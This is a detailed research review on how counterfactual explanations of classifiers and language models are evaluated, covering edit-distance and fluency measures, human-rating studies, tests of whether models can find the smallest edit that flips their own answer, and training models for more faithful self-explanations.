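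However, edit distance would make a poor measure of fluency. An unedited sentence has a distance of 0 and reads as well as the original, but it explains nothing. Polyjuice changed more than twice as much text as RELITC, yet native speakers rated the two almost equally fluent. The correlation between edit distance and plausibility was only −0.12, so there is no good evidence that experts find smaller edits more believable.

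### Seven measures and 167 people

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite a survey of 100 studies of counterfactuals, of which only 21 percent included users and only 7 percent used people's judgments to compare methods. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) made a wider check in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They used tables of features instead of text, so they did not measure fluency, but several of their measures have counterparts in text.

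The models predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. One program generated all the counterfactuals, and every one in the study flipped the model's prediction. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of the 85 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues also averaged these five ratings into one quality score.

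They computed seven automatic measures:

- the number of features changed
- the total size of the changes
- the distance to the nearest training examples
- how independent the changed features are of one another
- the confidence of the explained model and a second classifier in the target label, multiplied together
- whether the result is closer to real examples of its new label than to those of other labels
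- how much of the model's original prediction depended on the changed features

Over all 85 counterfactuals, only closeness to real examples of the new label correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The correlations differed by topic, sometimes in sign. For mushrooms, four measures, including the number of features changed, correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For weight categories, three measures correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. The independence of the changed features correlated negatively for mushrooms and positively for weight.

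Liedeker and colleagues infer that people want small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for weight. These preferences may be reversed, because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers were better. The reported averages appear to use this scale, and the researchers don't mention reversing it before computing the correlations. If they didn't, people wanted more comprehensive explanations for mushrooms and small changes for weight. Either way, a measure whose correlation with ratings changes sign between datasets can't replace ratings in a new dataset.

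Combining the measures did not help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of prediction model and tested them on counterfactuals held out of training. They scored the predictions by:

R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. Linear models averaged −1.25, and random forests, the best of the five, averaged −0.47. These results are weaker evidence than the number of combinations suggests, because each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, too few to fit seven measures reliably. Within one dataset, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or stronger. The results make a close match between the measures and the ratings unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

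Training models directly on people's ratings looks more promising. Domnich and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual scenarios for qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust, then trained language models to predict each rating as one of three levels. Accuracy reached 85 percent with this training, compared with at most 63 percent without it. With only 30 scenarios, the study gives little evidence of how such a model would do on a new subject, and central bank statements would be a hard test because of their specialist terms.

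## Finding the smallest edit by testing every possible input

Edit distance measures how much an editor changed a text, but not whether a smaller change would have been enough. If an editor changes 30 tokens of a review, the score is the same whether the classifier would have switched after 2 changes or only after 30. Telling these cases apart requires finding the closest text that flips the explained model's answer, and ordinary text has far too many candidates for that. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses inputs simple enough to test every one. It studies language models that write counterfactuals for their own answers, so the model being explained is also the editor.

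### A complete map of each model's answers

Each input is a fixed template with two to four blanks filled in. One template has blanks for a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the question is whether the price is above or below $1,500,000. With 20 possible areas, 5 bedroom counts, 4 bathroom counts and 4 floor counts, there are 1,600 possible houses. A second template has blanks for a person's age and education, and the question is whether their income exceeds $50,000 (1,920 combinations). The third has blanks for a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the question is about heart disease (1,936 combinations).

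Mayne and colleagues asked seven language models about every combination, which gave them a complete map of each model's decision boundary. For every input, they then asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer, and they looked up the revised input on the map. The model gave the answers on the map in separate conversations, so its earlier answer couldn't influence them. The study measures only model flips, so it doesn't matter whether the model is right about house prices.

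Each model received two kinds of request. One asked for a revision that would change the answer, and the other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate its size.

### Measuring the excess

The study uses Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over the p features:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σ |xₖ − xₖ′| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

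The distance uses the rank of each education level and counts a change of sex as 1. It is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs at opposite ends of every range.

In one example from the paper, DeepSeek-R1 70B had put a house with 8,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors above the price threshold. Asked for a revision, it returned a house with 2,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is:

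(6,000/9,500 + 0/4 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 ≈ 0.408

Suppose the map shows that the closest house with the other answer has 6,000 square feet and is otherwise the same as the original. It is (2,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.053, away. The revision then went 0.355 further than necessary. With x* as the closest input that flips the answer, the general formula is:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Mayne and colleagues average this over the edits that flip the answer. They also report exact matches, the share of all inputs for which the model's edit flips the answer with the smallest possible change.

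A low excess distance means little without the flip rate. A program that always changed the floor area by 500 square feet, the smallest possible change to a house, would have an excess distance of 0 because no flip could be smaller. But it could flip the label only for houses right next to the boundary.

### Edits that flip the answer or stay small

The table averages the results of the seven models.

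| Dataset | Request | Flip rate (explained model), % | Excess distance | Exact matches, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any revision | 97.1 | 0.13 | 8.5 |
| Income | smallest revision | 36.3 | 0.02 | 18.1 |
| House prices | any revision | 95.6 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| House prices | smallest revision | 19.6 | 0.03 | 12.4 |
| Heart disease | any revision | 97.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Heart disease | smallest revision | 27.1 | 0.02 | 14.4 |

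When allowed any revision, OpenAI's o3 flipped its own answer every time, but its excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. An excess of 0.42 is like changing all four features of a house too much, by about 4,000 square feet, 1.7 bedrooms, 1.3 bathrooms and 1.3 floors. In 46 percent of the edits meant to raise a house's price above $1,500,000, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset. Such an edit shows that o3 gives very large houses a high price, but it doesn't show where o3's answer changes.

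When asked for the smallest revision, the models mostly changed too little. Exact matches averaged 14.9 percent over all models and datasets, and no model got above 32 percent on any dataset.

The low excess distances for this request don't show that the models were better at finding the smallest edit. About half of the flips on income and heart disease, and 63 percent on house prices, exactly matched the smallest possible edit. Mayne and colleagues explain that the models' small edits crossed the boundary only when the original was already close to it, and there a small edit that works is often the smallest one possible. The two averages also cover different inputs. For o3 on house prices, the 0.42 covers all 1,600 houses, while the 0.01 from the second request covers only the 40 percent that flipped.

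MiCE and iFlip avoid this problem by running the explained model on each edit and trying again if the edit fails. The models in this study had one attempt and no way to test it.

### Checking the result

Mayne and colleagues varied the experiment in several ways, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. With three other distance measures, including one based on semantic similarity, Llama still flipped every answer when free to make any revision, but only about 12 percent when asked for the smallest. The paper presents these as house-price results, but the row for Gower's distance repeats Llama's income figures exactly, so this test may have used the income data. They also tried 20 wordings of each request on house prices, and none produced edits that were both small and successful. More randomness in the models' outputs barely changed the overall pattern in the main experiment.

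Another possible explanation is that the boundary moves with the phrasing of the question, so an edit that fails under one phrasing could succeed under another. To test this, Mayne and colleagues rewrote the income question in 50 ways and had Llama answer each version for the whole dataset. The answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of the failed edits failed under all 50 versions. Even if the remaining 8.6 percent counted as successes, Llama's flip rate would rise only from 15 to about 22 percent.

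That test covers one model and one dataset. The boundary may be less certain for o3, because users can't turn off its randomness. A stray answer on o3's map could make the nearest flip appear closer to the original than it usually is, and o3's edits would then look more excessive than they were.

### Why the models miss their own boundaries

To find the smallest edit, a model must be able to compare distances. Mayne and colleagues tested this ability separately. They gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest to the original. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The table compares the results with the flip rates for the smallest revision.

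| Model | Reasons before answering | Closest house identified, % | Income flips, % | House-price flips, % | Heart-disease flips, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | no | 58 | 50 | 15 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 72 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | no | 71 | 67 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 72 | 52 | 19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | yes | 99 | 11 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | yes | 100 | 10 | 21 | 25 |
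| o3 | yes | 100 | 50 | 40 | 32 |

The three reasoning models rarely made mistakes with distances, yet the two DeepSeek models had the lowest flip rates on income. Gemma was the worst at comparing distances but still flipped half of its income answers. Poor arithmetic therefore can't be the main obstacle, at least for the reasoning models. The prompt also put the other four models at a disadvantage by telling them to return only the revised data, so they couldn't compare candidates in writing.

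A model must also predict how it would answer the edited input. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found no attempt to make this prediction. The traces are about what makes houses expensive in general, and they often describe the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model.

They then gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a six-step plan for testing at least five candidate edits. For each candidate, the model had to predict its own answer to the edited input, then move closer to the original if it predicted a flip or further away if it didn't. The flip rate rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the original house had 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors. DeepSeek identified removing 500 square feet as the smallest possible change, then predicted that this would bring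 the price below $1,500,000, which is hard to believe because the house would still be near the top of every range.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. Language models learn to predict text about the world and to give good answers, but standard training never rewards them for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation. The researchers conclude that accurate self-prediction probably requires new training objectives.

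Later work gives this some support. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict whether a phrase inserted into a question had changed their own answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. But this training didn't teach the models to mention the influential phrase when explaining an answer. Teaching them to do that required a separate reward.

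*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) mainly uses real user prompts. For one prompt, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Training models on many such experiments made them better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, even for kinds of prompts absent from the training data. In both studies, the model is given an edit and only has to judge whether it matters, which is easier than finding the smallest edit that does. Still, a model that could judge single edits reliably could use the six-step plan to search for a small one.

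### From templates to ordinary text

Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on richer inputs, since they already fail with two to four features. Ordinary text does make the smallest edit harder to find, because there are more possible edits to search, but a small edit that merely flips the answer may be easier to write. A model can learn from English text that replacing "dull" with "sharp" reverses an opinion, but it can't learn from that text the floor area at which its own price estimate passes $1,500,000. Model size may also matter more for ordinary text, where Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were better at flipping their own answers, whereas the templates showed no clear link between general ability and success.

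The templates also don't account for plausibility. A complete set of combinations includes 17-year-olds with doctorates and a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms on four floors. If the closest input that flips the label is one of these, a model that returns a more realistic input gets a higher excess distance.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the smallest-edit test on newer ones. The nearest study is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on similar templates. Each model answered a question and explained its answer in words. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement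 that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained information about how the models decide. About 6 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

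This test is easier for a model than finding its decision boundary. An explanation that a patient's age was decisive helps to predict the model's answer for an older patient, even if the model can't identify the age at which its answer would change. The results therefore don't show whether current models could find the smallest edit.

### Sending an edit back to the editor

No one can map a model's answers to every possible review, but one flip is available for free. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, feed an editor's output back to the same editor. Suppose the editor turns x into x′ and flips the classifier's answer. It must now edit x′ so that the answer flips again. The original text would do, because the classifier gives it the other label, and it is only d(x, x′) away. The second edit, x″, therefore never needs to be larger than the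 first. Filandrianos and colleagues call any surplus inconsistency:

inconsistency = max(0, d(x′, x″) − d(x, x′))

Edit A in the worked example changes two tokens, "dull" and "flat". If the editor then changed five tokens to make the review negative again, the inconsistency would be 3. In an example from the paper, MiCE changed "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!" and, when editing it back, added a space that the original didn't have.

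The closest flip from x′ can't be further away than x, so the second edit's inconsistency is a lower bound on its excess distance. Computing this bound doesn't require a search through every text. A positive value proves that a smaller edit existed, but the edit may still not be the smallest if the value is 0. For example, edit C uses nine token edits to replace the whole sentence. An editor that then restored the original would make nine more and score 0, although two would have been enough to flip the original answer.

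The proof requires that the first edit flipped the answer, that the editor can undo its own changes, and that the distance is the same in both directions. A plain count of token edits meets this last requirement, but MiCE's score doesn't, because it divides the count by the length of the text being edited. Edit D would score 2/9 when made and 2/11 when undone.

Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the process on 500 film reviews and about 7,000 discussion-group posts. The table shows the average inconsistency in tokens.

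| Editor | Reviews, first repeat | Reviews, first two repeats | Reviews, nine repeats | Posts, first repeat | Posts, nine repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 5.95 | 4.73 | 11.11 | 6.11 |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 4.65 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The first repeat takes a review back to its original label, and the second takes it away again. MiCE's average for the second repeat alone is:

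2 × 5.95 − 0.86 = 11.04

MiCE thus used less than one unnecessary token to return to the original label, but at least 11 to leave it again. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that returning is easier because leftover words from the original review push the classifier towards its first answer. An excess of 11 tokens is substantial, since MiCE's edits to film reviews average about 40 words.

Polyjuice's scores are too lenient because the bound is weakest when the first edit is much larger than necessary. In 83 percent of its first two edits to film reviews, Polyjuice deleted more than 70 percent of the text, and reviews shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 29. Undoing such a cut takes about 175 token edits, so the next edit counts as inconsistent only if it is larger than that. Even rewriting all 29 remaining tokens would score 0.

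TextFooler's low scores also need care because it flipped the classifier's answer on only 62 percent of the reviews at the first step, and Filandrianos and colleagues kept its failed edits for the later steps. After a failed edit, the original and the edited text have the same label, so the original can no longer be used to judge how small the next edit could be.

MiCE's score on the discussion-group posts may make it look worse than it is. MiCE has to aim for one particular topic out of many, the classifier's second choice, while the other two editors may aim for any new topic. If MiCE's target isn't the original topic, restoring the original post would not count as a success, and MiCE may have needed a larger edit.

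With repeated editing, MiCE's flip rate on 500 reviews fell from 100 percent at the first step to 86 percent at the ninth, so its perfect initial score depended on the texts it started from.

The same reasoning works with any edit known to flip the classifier, including one written by a person. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with expert edits that also flipped the classifier. On average, MiCE's were larger by 3 percent of the review, or about 7 words in 230, so they were at least that much larger than necessary. This bound applies to MiCE's first edits, whereas sending an edit back tests only the later ones.

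## Language models that edit a text to explain their own answer

Researchers can look up the smallest edit for a house described by four numbers but not for a film review, although a review is closer to the texts that people want explained. Kalyvas and colleagues tested self-explanation on film reviews and sentence pairs, using ten models in total, with Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion. Each model first labels a review as positive or negative, or a sentence pair by whether one sentence follows from the other. It then edits the text to reverse that label with minimal changes, and finally labels the edited text.

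Whether an edit succeeds depends only on the model's own answers. In the paper's example, the model wrongly agrees that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. Replacing "animal" with "cat" changes the model's answer to no, which was already the correct answer before the edit.

The basic editing request tests self-knowledge less directly than it seems to, because the model isn't told that it is the classifier. The request states how the text "was classified" and asks for changes that would make "the classifier" answer differently.

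### Checking the edit in a fresh conversation

The last step has to happen in a new conversation, because the editing request names the label that the edit should produce. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured how much this matters in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They had seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts from six datasets, and checked each edit twice, once in a new conversation and once with the first answer and the editing request still in the conversation.

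The difference was largest for school maths problems, which the models had to revise so that the answer became a given number. Mistral 24B gave the requested number for 0 percent of its revised problems in a new conversation, but for 86 percent when the request was still in the conversation. It could apparently repeat the number without solving the problem. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. To make the answer 25, it changed the first 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3. The correct answer was then 22, and in a new conversation the model answered 26.

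Keeping the request in the model's context doesn't always raise the success rate. For DeepSeek-R1 32B, a reasoning model, it lowered the rate on film-review sentences from 92 to 54 percent. The rate measured with the request in context can therefore be higher or lower than the rate from a fresh test, and can't replace it.

### The share of edits that fall on human evidence

Kalyvas and colleagues add a measure of where the edits fall. People had already marked the words in each text that they considered evidence for its label. The measure, here called evidence precision, is:

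evidence precision = edits to marked words / all edits

An insertion counts as an edit to marked words if it falls inside a marked passage. The paper gives two edits of the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose people had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage". One edit produces "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." It replaces or deletes seven words, of which five are marked, so its evidence precision is 5/7, or 0.71. The other changes only "dull", "predictable" and "failed", and ends with "managed to engage the audience". All three words are marked, so its evidence precision is 1.

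The score can depend on small choices by the annotators. In the worked example from the start of this report, edit D inserts "not" before "dull" and "flat". It scores 1 if the annotators marked "is dull" and "is flat", and 0 if they marked only the adjectives. The score also depends on what share of the text they marked, because an editor that changed words at random would score about that share. A score of 0.4 is therefore well above chance if they marked a tenth of the words, but below chance if they marked half.

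### What improves with model size

Larger models flipped their own answers far more often and made more of their edits to the marked words. Model size was much less related to how much of the original text the models kept.

| Measure | Rank correlation with model size | Average change per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (explained model) | 0.87 | 11.9 points |
| Evidence precision | 0.78 | 3.2 points |
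| Closeness | 0.32 | 1.4 points |
| Semantic similarity | 0.16 | 1.0 point |

The last row is compatible with no effect at all. Larger models therefore didn't get their extra flips just by rewriting more.

The gain of 12 points per doubling is an average, and the curve flattens for larger models. With the basic request, the Llama models flipped 3 percent of their review labels at 1 billion parameters, 44 percent at 3 billion, 80 percent at 8 billion and 82 percent at 70 billion, so nearly all of the gain came by 8 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a model in which each doubling of size doubles the odds of a flip. This fits the upper end of the curve better, because a doubling then raises a flip rate of 50 percent to 67 percent but a rate of 90 percent only to 95 percent.

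They conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But larger models may simply be better at the task, which would also explain the results. A model that writes a clearly positive review and then classifies it as positive will flip its label, even if it can't locate the evidence behind its original prediction. A very small model that labels almost every review negative can rarely flip that label, whatever it writes. Reporting how accurately each model classified the texts would help separate these explanations.

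Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between general ability and success on their templates. Part of the difference is that their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and above that size the link largely disappears in the newer results too. In those results, Qwen 72B had a higher flip rate than Qwen 32B in three of the six combinations of task and prompt, and a lower one in the other three.

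The two studies also measure edits differently. Mayne and colleagues could check whether an edit was the smallest possible, while closeness measures only how much of the text was kept. With the basic request, Qwen 72B flipped 94 percent of its review labels at a closeness of 0.78. In a 300-word review, that is about 66 word edits, when two might have been enough. As on the templates, a high flip rate can come with edits much larger than necessary.

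Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results mostly favor larger models, although they say that smaller models tended to do better. In 18 comparisons between two model sizes from the same developer, the larger model reached the requested answer more often in 12 and less often in 5.

### Naming the reasons first

Kalyvas and colleagues tried two other prompts. One keeps the first label and the editing request in the same conversation, but the final check is still separate. The other, like the guided version of FIZLE, asks the model to list the words that caused its label and edit only those words. The table gives averages over both tasks, calculated from the published results.

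| Models | Prompt | Flip rate (explained model), % | Closeness | Evidence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Basic request | 62 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| All ten | Same conversation | 65 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| All ten | Reasons first | 63 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Three largest Qwen models | Basic request | 90 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Three largest Qwen models | Same conversation | 91 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Three largest Qwen models | Reasons first | 84 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

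Naming the reasons first made edits smaller and more like what people would change. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that this makes the explanations look better but flip the model's answer less often. The flip rate was lower than with the same-conversation prompt, but over all ten models it was about the same as with the basic request. For the three largest Qwen models, it was lower than with either prompt.

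Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found mixed results, but theirs support the warning for larger models on sentiment. On film-review sentences, naming reasons first lowered the success rate of all four models with at least 24 billion parameters, from an average of 96 percent to 82 percent. It sometimes helped on other tasks, and it did not consistently make edits smaller.

The restriction to listed words probably explains much of this. It almost necessarily makes edits smaller, and it steers them towards words that sound like reasons. If the model's label also depends on a word that isn't on the list, the edit can't change that word and may fail. Because both changes to the prompt were made at once, the experiment can't show whether naming reasons would do any harm without the restriction.

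### Is agreement with people a virtue?

Kalyvas and colleagues treat high evidence precision as a good sign. They consider a self-explanation meaningful when the model changes its answer by editing the evidence for that answer. Such an edit is also easy to follow, and if it flips the answer, it shows that the model responds to words that should affect its answer.

But evidence precision gives low scores to edits that expose a fault in the model. Edit B, which flips the classifier's label by changing "plot" to "storyline", scores 0. MiCE's change of a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 also scores 0, unless the annotators marked the rating. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using correct labels in tests of faithfulness applies equally to using words that annotators marked.

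In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This test doesn't depend on which evidence people would use. If a classifier follows a review's star rating and ignores its text, an explanation that edits the praise would look sensible to people but mislead them about how the classifier will label the next review. A classifier should ideally use the same evidence as people, but an explanation should show this only when it is true.

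Evidence precision is therefore useful for describing edits that have already flipped the answer. For those edits, a high score suggests that the model uses the same evidence as people, and a low score is something for a developer to investigate. If an edit changes all the right words and the answer stays the same, the high score is a warning. The published correlations don't show how often that happens, because flip rate and evidence precision could both rise with model size even if the edits that flip the answer aren't the ones with high precision. Comparing the evidence precision of successful and failed edits by the same model would test this more directly.

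### Any new label or the requested one

The usual flip rate counts a change to any new label, so it is an any-label rate. With more than two labels, researchers can also count only the edits that reach the requested label yᵢ′:

requested-label rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

This rate can't exceed the any-label rate, because the requested label always differs from the original answer. *Macro* reports both rates for four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models edit texts in seven languages to change their own answers. The texts are sentences on seven topics and Bible verses in six classes, such as grace, sin and violence.

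One verse tells a servant of the Lord to be gentle toward all, and Qwen3-8B labeled it "grace". After training, the model made the servant "cruel toward all" in English, unjust in Arabic and harsh in German. It then labeled the three versions "violence", "sin" and "faith". All three count toward the any-label rate, but a request for any one of those labels would have succeeded in only one language.

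The choice of rate can reverse a comparison between methods. One method has the model edit the English text and then translate the result. For Gemma 3 4B on the Bible verses, this method had a higher average any-label rate in the six other languages than editing directly (88 percent against 53), but a lower requested-label rate (31 percent against 38).

Most of those extra flips are probably useless as explanations. In German, the edit distance averaged eight times the length of the original verse. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so the outputs must have been about eight times as long as the originals on average, far more than translation alone would add. Average perplexity over the six languages also fell from 30 to 14, but much longer texts would be expected to have lower perplexity, so the drop isn't good evidence of better writing.

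The requested-label rate depends on which labels the researchers request. Changing a text from one label to another was often much harder than the reverse. In relative terms, the two success rates differed by an average of 32 percent for topics and 82 percent for Bible verses.

### Differences between languages

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* compares six languages, but the model being explained is a separate classifier, a multilingual version of BERT. When Llama 3.3 70B edited sentence pairs, the any-label rate was 51 percent in English and 34 percent in Swahili, but on news-style topics it was 91 percent in Swahili, 87 percent in English and 78 percent in German.

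Some of this is due to the classifier, which was right about only 38 percent of the Arabic topic sentences. Edits flipped its answer on 88 to 89 percent of them, but a program that picked one of the seven topics at random each time would change its answer about 86 percent of the time (6/7). The high Arabic rate is therefore weak evidence that the edits were good.

Perplexity is also hard to compare. Edited Hindi topic sentences had perplexities between 4 and 5, while unedited ones averaged 42. Better writing is unlikely to explain such a large drop, although the paper interprets the low scores as better fluency.

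Reading the edits revealed problems that the flip rate doesn't distinguish. Some edits were unchanged copies of the original, which made up 6.7 percent of the topic edits. Others only added a negation, contradicted themselves or were in the wrong language. Many topic edits that flipped the classifier's prediction did not change the text enough to change the correct label.

The study found higher flip rates overall in English, German and Spanish than in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *Macro* found that no language was consistently best and suggests that the best language depends on the model being explained. That seems right, since the flip rate depends on both how well a model edits text in a language and how stable the classifier's answers are in that language.

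### Training models on the scores

Researchers can train models to get better at explaining themselves this way. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, limited edits to a single word so that a model couldn't raise its flip rate by changing more. They built training examples from the model's own behavior instead of evidence marked by people. They hid each word of a text in turn, measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, and replaced the most influential word with one that suited the second most likely label.

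After training, 60 percent of a 13-billion-parameter model's one-word edits to tweets flipped its answer, up from 30 percent. On news the rate rose from 5 to 42 percent, but on sentence pairs it fell from 24 to 19 percent. Training the model on correct labels instead didn't help, so practice at classification alone doesn't explain the gains.

*Macro* trains on the usual measures directly. For each text, the model writes ten edits, and a program adds up three scores for each:

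- **Flip:** 1 if the edit reaches the requested label, otherwise 0.
- **Margin:** a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more clearly the new label beats the old one or, if the edit fails, the further support for the old label has dropped.
- **Size:** one minus the edit distance divided by the original's length.

Suppose success, margin score and closeness to the original text have equal weight. A successful edit with a margin score of 0.8 that changes 30 percent of the text gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.7, or 2.5. A failed edit with a margin score of 0.55 that changes 5 percent gets 1.5. A successful rewrite with a margin score of 0.9 and a distance of 120 percent gets 1.7, only slightly more than the failed edit. The highest- and lowest-scoring edits form a pair, and training makes the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second. If one of the ten edits is an unchanged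 copy, it always takes the second place in the pair.

The table averages the published results over four models, seven languages and both datasets.

| Training | Any-label rate, % | Requested-label rate, % | Semantic similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 49 | 0.65 | 32 |
| Good examples only | 68 | not reported | 0.64 | 24 |
| Good and bad examples | 69 | 54 | 0.67 | 26 |

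Training on pairs modestly improved every measure in the table. *Macro* concludes that this training raises the flip rate without making edits less minimal. That holds for semantic similarity, but the average edit distance rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52 of the original's length, so the edits are still large after training. In Chinese, edit distance rose for every model on both datasets.

Removing one score at a time from training shows what each contributes. For Qwen3-8B on English topics, removing the flip score lowered the any-label rate from 74 to 53 percent. Removing the size score raised the rate from 74 to 93 percent and improved perplexity from 38 to 29, but similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.35. The flip rate and perplexity alone would not have revealed that the model had started rewriting whole sentences.

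No people rated these edits, so the results don't show whether readers would find them clearer or more natural. Training also changes the model being explained. The trained model both writes the edits and labels them, so part of the higher flip rate could come from its answers becoming easier to flip. *Macro* reports that the trained models classify ordinary texts about as accurately as before, and some more accurately. But two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about edited texts, so the decision boundary may still have moved. Having the untrained model label the trained model's edits would show how much of the gain comes from better editing.
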